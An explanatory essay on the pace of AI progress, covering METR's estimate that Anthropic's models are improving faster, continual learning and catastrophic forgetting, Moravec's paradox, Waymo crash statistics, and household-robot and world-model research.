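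The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and the scores still rose 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast afterwards. Most of these methods therefore show some acceleration, but the estimate of about two depends on which method is used.

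METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI helping to do the research, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If METR is right, this poses a problem for both sides of the argument about processing power.

Anthropic's own staff report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress could still only double if the speed-up applied to part of the work. Suppose AI makes 55% of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% alone. The project then takes

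0.45 + 0.55 / 12 = 0.50

of the original time. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had in fact worked 19% more slowly. Those tools are now old, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to distrust any such survey.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

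The disagreement matters for safety as well as forecasting. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. The company said in August that its models had not reached that point. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

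METR's findings and Naam's can be reconciled. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and McCandlish accepts METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A system that fails at most long jobs can still be very useful to a researcher who gives it twenty short jobs a day, discards the bad results and repairs the rest. The researcher supplies the missing context and remembers from one day to the next what went wrong.

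### The first hour on the job

People get better at a job by doing it. A new accountant spends the first week asking where things are, and a year later knows which clients pay late and which of the manager's deadlines are real. Second Thoughts describes current models as doing everything "in their first hour on the job". A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't improve with experience as the accountant does.

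Developers work around this in two main ways. One is to put more material in the context window, the text a model can take in at once. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take just over six days to read. In a standard transformer, doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. Engineers have found designs that need less computation, but a year in an office would still fill the window many times over.

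The other way is to have the model write notes and read them later. This works well for facts, such as which client wants invoices on paper, and it helped Astra with the ARC-AGI-3 games. But notes can hold only what someone can put into words, and Neisser and Selfridge noticed that people can't explain many of their own judgements. A model that relies on writing itself instructions may have the same problem, unless it can save enough good examples to learn from instead.

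The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it works, but learning one thing can erase another because a network stores everything in shared weights. This can happen even in a toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0. The first task requires *a* + *b* to equal 2, and training raises each weight to 1. The second task requires only that *a* equal 0, so training lowers *a* to 0 and leaves *b* at 1. The network now does the second task perfectly but gets the first wrong, because *a* + *b* is 1.

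The network could have learned both tasks, since *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 solves them both. Alternating between the tasks during training would have produced those values. Training on the second task alone included nothing to preserve performance on the first.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They trained a small network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two, and it quickly lost most of its ability to add one. Companies avoid the problem by mixing old material with new when they train the next model. They can do this every few months for a whole product, but it would be impractical to retrain each customer's copy this way every evening.

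Long projects also give a model little to learn from. Second Thoughts points out that ordinary reinforcement learning gets roughly one bit of information from each attempt, namely whether it succeeded. For a month-long task, that would be one bit a month, whereas a person on the same project learns something from nearly every conversation.

### Learning without erasing

Researchers have made some progress on reducing forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a language model a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which it uses for each token. To teach the model a new fact, they changed only the slots it used much more heavily for that fact than for ordinary text. They then measured forgetting by asking the model general-knowledge questions.

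| Way of teaching the new facts | Fall in the score on older questions |
|---|---|
| Adjusting all the weights | 89% |
| Adjusting a small added set of weights | 71% |
| Adjusting only the selected memory slots | 11% |

The model learned about as many new facts with each method. But the model was small, and isolated facts are much easier to confine to a few slots than a skill like negotiating.

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT worked on how a model should study. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them, then answered questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers. The model got 32.7% of the questions right before studying. Training on the passage itself raised the score only to 33.5%, while training on its own notes raised it to 47.0%. But when the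 model studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones, so the method solved a different part of the problem from Lin's.

### Does a general intelligence have to remember?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. He compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one a page of written advice. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the advice became. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seemed to agree at GPT-5's launch in 2025, where Second Thoughts reports he said that AGI would arrive when AI systems could learn continuously.

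Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier. Broad training gives a model more knowledge than any employee acquires on the job, and a long context window may supply much of the rest. METR's results give this view some support, because the time horizon rose from minutes to a working week even though each model's weights stayed fixed after release. The ease of copying software also supports it, because if a company finds a way to teach one copy of a model a skill, it can give that skill to every copy, whereas each new accountant has to start again.

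Testing whether an AI agent can learn on the job doesn't require a definition of AGI. An employer could give an agent and a new recruit the same job for six months, let the agent keep notes freely, and count how often each repeated a mistake or needed the same correction twice. If the agent improved as steadily as the recruit, fixed weights would matter much less than Patel thinks. If it stopped improving after a few days, better notes and longer context windows would probably not be enough for jobs that people learn mainly by doing them.

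## Robots and cars: skills that people find easy

Many jobs that people learn mainly by doing are physical. A hotel cleaner picks up a wet glass, steps round a suitcase and opens a cupboard she has never seen before, all without much thought. Engineers have found it harder to build a robot that can do this reliably than to build a program that proves theorems.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox and often shorten it to the claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* points out that Moravec probably meant the narrower claim that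 reasoning takes little computation while perception and movement take a lot.

His explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. He believed abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, reasoning feels harder than walking because people are still much worse at it.

A skill's age can't be the whole explanation, because animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that natural selection must also have strongly favoured improvement in the skill. He suggests that people misjudge difficulty because they compare themselves with one another. Walking seems easy because nearly everyone can do it, while mathematics seems hard because a few people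 are vastly better at it than the rest. He therefore expected machines to take over sooner where the best people far outperform typical ones after the same amount of practice. His early candidates included software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics, and his later ones plumbing and surgery. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that forecast well.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. He thinks it describes what AI researchers find interesting. His examples fill all four combinations:

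| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | playing tic-tac-toe | playing soccer |
| Hard for people | searching the web | predicting stock prices |

Researchers rarely discuss tic-tac-toe, which is solved, or predicting stock prices, where they make almost no progress. If they look only at tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, human and machine difficulty will seem to be opposites.

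Narayanan also points out that recognising objects used to be a standard example of the paradox, until neural networks became good at it around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind those networks before Moravec's book came out, but they didn't yet have graphics chips to run them on. So a skill that evolved long ago can suddenly become easy for machines. He warns that the paradox gives people false comfort about robots.

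He is right that the popular version is too sweeping to predict much, but we still need to explain why programs beat every human at Go while robots struggle to clear a table. A lack of data may be part of the explanation. People have written down an enormous amount of language, but few have recorded the forces their fingers apply to a plate. One way to separate this explanation from Moravec's is to look at an everyday physical skill for which engineers did gather a lot of data, and driving is the best example so far.

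### Driverless cars

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By late 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 markets and had reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

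*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compares 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel with human driving on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo's cars had a 96% lower rate of injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

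The company employed those researchers, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Rise of the machines*, though they too needed Waymo's mileage figures. From 2021 to 2024, the period studied, companies had to report even minor scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so the IIHS team read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. The human rate was about four per million, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did.

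The advantage varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars' crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The cars also stayed off freeways during the study, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

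Empty driverless cars make the injury figures look better than they should, because they have nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering several companies, found that 44% of fairly serious crashes involving an occupied driverless car injured someone, compared with 14% for an empty one. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo. By a rough calculation from Jang's figures, the reduction would be about 70% if crashes involving empty cars had injured people as often as those involving occupied cars, which is still a large improvement.

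Waymo now reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones than human drivers across 270 million miles. That is too little driving to compare deaths, because American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three over the same distance.

### Maps, remote helpers and traffic cones

Waymo's cars are not general drivers. Engineers class them as Level 4, which means that they drive without supervision but only in approved places and conditions. In October, the Las Vegas service covered 24 square miles. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that Level 4 vehicles rely on detailed maps made in advance, which they compare with what their cameras and lidar detect. (Lidar measures distances with laser light.)

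When a car can't interpret a situation, it requests help from a person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet that then had 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They answer questions, and the car can reject their advice. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that supplying even one input can make someone a driver, so perhaps the cars should count as only driver-assisted during those moments. That classification matters for regulation, but 70 people clearly aren't steering thousands of cars.

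Roadworks cause trouble for driverless cars because they make the map wrong. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 after several drove into active construction zones, and that the company suspended freeway rides everywhere. Eleven cars had entered closed freeway lanes since the start of October. Three did so on one day, three days after Waymo had changed its operations to avoid such closures. None of the cases caused a collision or an injury.

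Other failures involve people's signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a car that followed a police officer's directions, then crashed after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Federal investigators are also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of these incidents happened after a software update meant to prevent them.

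Human drivers make all these mistakes too, and eleven wrong turns in several million rides is a low rate. But the mistakes support the sceptics on one point, because an adult who has learned what traffic cones mean rarely needs a new lesson for each arrangement.

### A hundred hours behind the wheel

Second Thoughts notes that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's vehicles have logged millions of hours. At an average of 25 miles an hour, their 270 million miles would take about 11 million hours, which is 110,000 times as long as 100 hours.

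The ratio is only a rough guide. The cars drove most of those miles when they could already drive well, and were carrying passengers rather than learning from scratch. The teenager has also spent some 16 years watching things move before the first lesson. On the other hand, the figure leaves out simulated driving, which Waymo counts in billions of miles.

People learn to drive with much less practice than machines need, as the saying "computers are stupid, people are smart" would suggest. But a hundred hours of practice doesn't make someone a good driver, and new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones. After their longer training, Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the roads where they operate. Waymo can also copy any improvement to its whole fleet.

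If driving is an old skill in Moravec's sense, enough data and engineering can overcome evolution's head start. But driving is unusually well suited to machines. Roads have markings and rules, and cars have only a few controls. A car should also avoid touching anything, while a household robot has to touch things all day.

### How an instruction becomes a movement

Many of the most capable household robots use a vision-language-action model. Engineers usually start from a network already trained on pictures and text, so it has some idea of what a sink is before it controls an arm. The robot then works in a loop:

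1. Cameras photograph the scene, and the network divides each picture into small patches that it processes much like tokens of text.
2. The network combines these with the instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink", and with the current positions of the robot's joints.
3. It produces a short series of movements, which the motors carry out.
4. The cameras photograph the new scene, and the loop starts again.

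A model can produce the movements by treating them as words. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represents each part of a movement as a whole number from 0 to 255 and predicts these numbers as a language model predicts text. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres left or right in one step, 0 means 5 centimetres left and 192 means about 2.5 centimetres right.

Newer models often generate a whole second of smooth movement at once, starting from random numbers and refining them in several rounds. This helps them avoid averaging different demonstrations of the same task. If half the people who demonstrated a task reached round the left side of a cup and half round the right, a model that learned the average path would knock the cup over. A newer model can settle on either side, depending on the random numbers it starts from.

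The demonstrations come mainly from people who operate robots by remote control. Collecting them is slow, because an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time.

### Unfamiliar kitchens

*π0.5* (2025), a paper from the San Francisco robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes one of the better tests of household robots. The company trained a model on about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web. It then tested the robots in homes that were not in the training data, asking them to put dishes in a sink, put things away in drawers and tidy bedrooms. Some of these jobs took 10 to 15 minutes.

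The robots often completed the tasks, which earlier systems rarely did outside the laboratory. The company gave credit for partial progress, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The model trained on data from about 100 homes did about as well in a new home as one trained on data from that home.

The failures were ordinary. The robot had trouble with some unfamiliar drawer handles. Its own arm could block its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. Sometimes it opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away. The company chose the tasks and did the scoring, so the results may not show how often a robot would succeed in other people's kitchens.

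The BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by Stanford researchers, allows a fairer comparison because every team uses the same simulated houses. The 2025 contest had 50 tasks, including picking up rubbish, hiding Easter eggs and making pizza. Teams could train on 10,000 demonstrations, totalling about 1,200 hours. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak report that their winning entry scored 26%, which includes credit for partly finished tasks. A finished task scores 100%, so the robot finished at most about a quarter of its attempts.

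The robot often fumbled objects or did steps in the wrong order. The demonstrations showed people succeeding, so they taught it little about what to do after dropping something. Training on all 50 tasks together helped, and the robot sometimes picked up a dropped object even though no demonstration of that task had shown it how. These results are from 2025, when language models were already winning gold medals in mathematics. Robots may have improved since.

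### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who compared a child's eyesight with a language model's text, thinks this gap shows that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. He says they know less about the physical world than a house cat does. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argues that an intelligent machine needs a world model, which predicts how each possible action would change a situation, so that the machine can compare actions before trying any of them.

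He also argues that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a 5,000-token answer has only a 0.7% chance (0.999^5000) of containing none. This argument is weak because it assumes that a model never notices and corrects a mistake. If that assumption were true, GPT-6 Astra's long, computer-checked proofs would be almost impossible.

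His point about prediction is more interesting. A system that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter. LeCun wants systems to predict a summary that leaves such details out. He and colleagues at Meta built one in 2025, called V-JEPA 2, and trained it on more than a million hours of video. In simplified form, training reduces

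error = | predicted summary of the hidden part − actual summary of the hidden part |

One network, the encoder, summarises the visible parts of a video. Another, the predictor, uses that summary to predict the summary of the parts that the researchers have hidden. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole video and provides the actual summary of the hidden parts.

The encoder could summarise every video as 0. The predictor would then always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. The researchers prevent this by making the second copy's weights slowly follow the first encoder's, instead of adjusting the second copy to reduce the error.

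To control a robot arm, the team trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how a movement would change the summary. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and then looks again. The team tested this in two laboratories that had supplied no training data and compared it with Octo, a robot model trained to imitate demonstrations.

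| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, the researchers also supplied pictures of intermediate stages, which may be why their scores are higher than the score for grasping alone. The system took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and moving the camera could cause errors. A 2026 successor, V-JEPA 2.1, also trains on the visible parts of each video, and the team reports a 20-point improvement in grasping.

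These results show that a machine can learn something useful about physical consequences from watching video, with little robot data, but they don't show that language models are a dead end. Moving a cup across a table is much simpler than tidying a stranger's bedroom, and the robots that tidied bedrooms used a network first trained on text and pictures. LeCun's weaker claim, that training on text alone won't produce a capable robot, has much better support. The two approaches can also be combined, and Waymo already uses a learned world model to generate driving scenes that its cars have rarely encountered.

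### Can thinking be separated from doing?

Melanie Mitchell doubts that robotics can be treated as a separate subject from the intelligence of language models. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she calls it a fallacy to assume that intelligence is all in the brain. She argues that human thought is closely bound up with perception, emotion and the body, and that nobody has shown that "pure" intelligence can be separated from these.

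Loading a dishwasher takes both physical skill and everyday knowledge, and it shows why the two are hard to separate. A person has to feel that a greasy plate is slipping and turn a pan so that it doesn't block the spray. She also has to know that hot water can crack a wooden bowl, and guess that someone is coming back for the half-full mug. A robot with perfect hands but no such knowledge could ruin the bowl, while a language model could explain the danger but would have no way to notice the plate slipping.

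Most definitions of AGI nevertheless leave out physical work. The ten-ability definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does, and Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) treats physical skill as optional. This makes sense because people can have general intelligence without physical skill. Stephen Hawking remained a great physicist after losing almost all movement, and children whose muscles are too weak for them ever to walk can develop normal intelligence.

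Their example doesn't fully answer Mitchell, because they still see, hear and feel the world and watch other people act in it. They show that intelligence doesn't need physical skill, but not whether it needs physical understanding. Models are weak at physical understanding too. In the comparison with 258 psychology experiments, Gemini matched people least well on physical reasoning. It therefore seems fair to leave folding shirts out of a definition of general intelligence, but not to leave out knowing what will happen when a stack of plates tips over.

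### Data, hardware or understanding

A simple way to test whether a robot's body is the problem is to have a person control it remotely. If the person can do a chore through the robot's cameras and arms, the body is good enough for that chore, and whatever is missing must be in the software. People had already completed every BEHAVIOR task this way in simulation, and had operated real robots through many household chores. Hardware still limits robots, since most have a poor sense of touch and a person working through one is much slower and clumsier than with bare hands. But these limits can't explain why the winning software earned only 26% on tasks that people had finished with the same simulated body.

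Lack of data explains more. The contest's 1,200 hours equal 50 days of continuous practice, which is tiny compared with the text that language models train on. The *π0.5* tests suggest that a robot copes better with an unfamiliar home after training on recordings from more homes. Waymo's history suggests that machines can acquire a physical skill through years of data collection and engineering.

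Yet the BEHAVIOR teams had about 200 demonstrations of each task. A person who had watched 200 demonstrations of hiding Easter eggs would not need another. Calling data the bottleneck therefore partly restates the problem, since robots need so much data only because their learning methods get so little from each example. Companies are both paying for more demonstrations and looking for better methods, and nobody yet knows which approach will first get a robot to load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar home.
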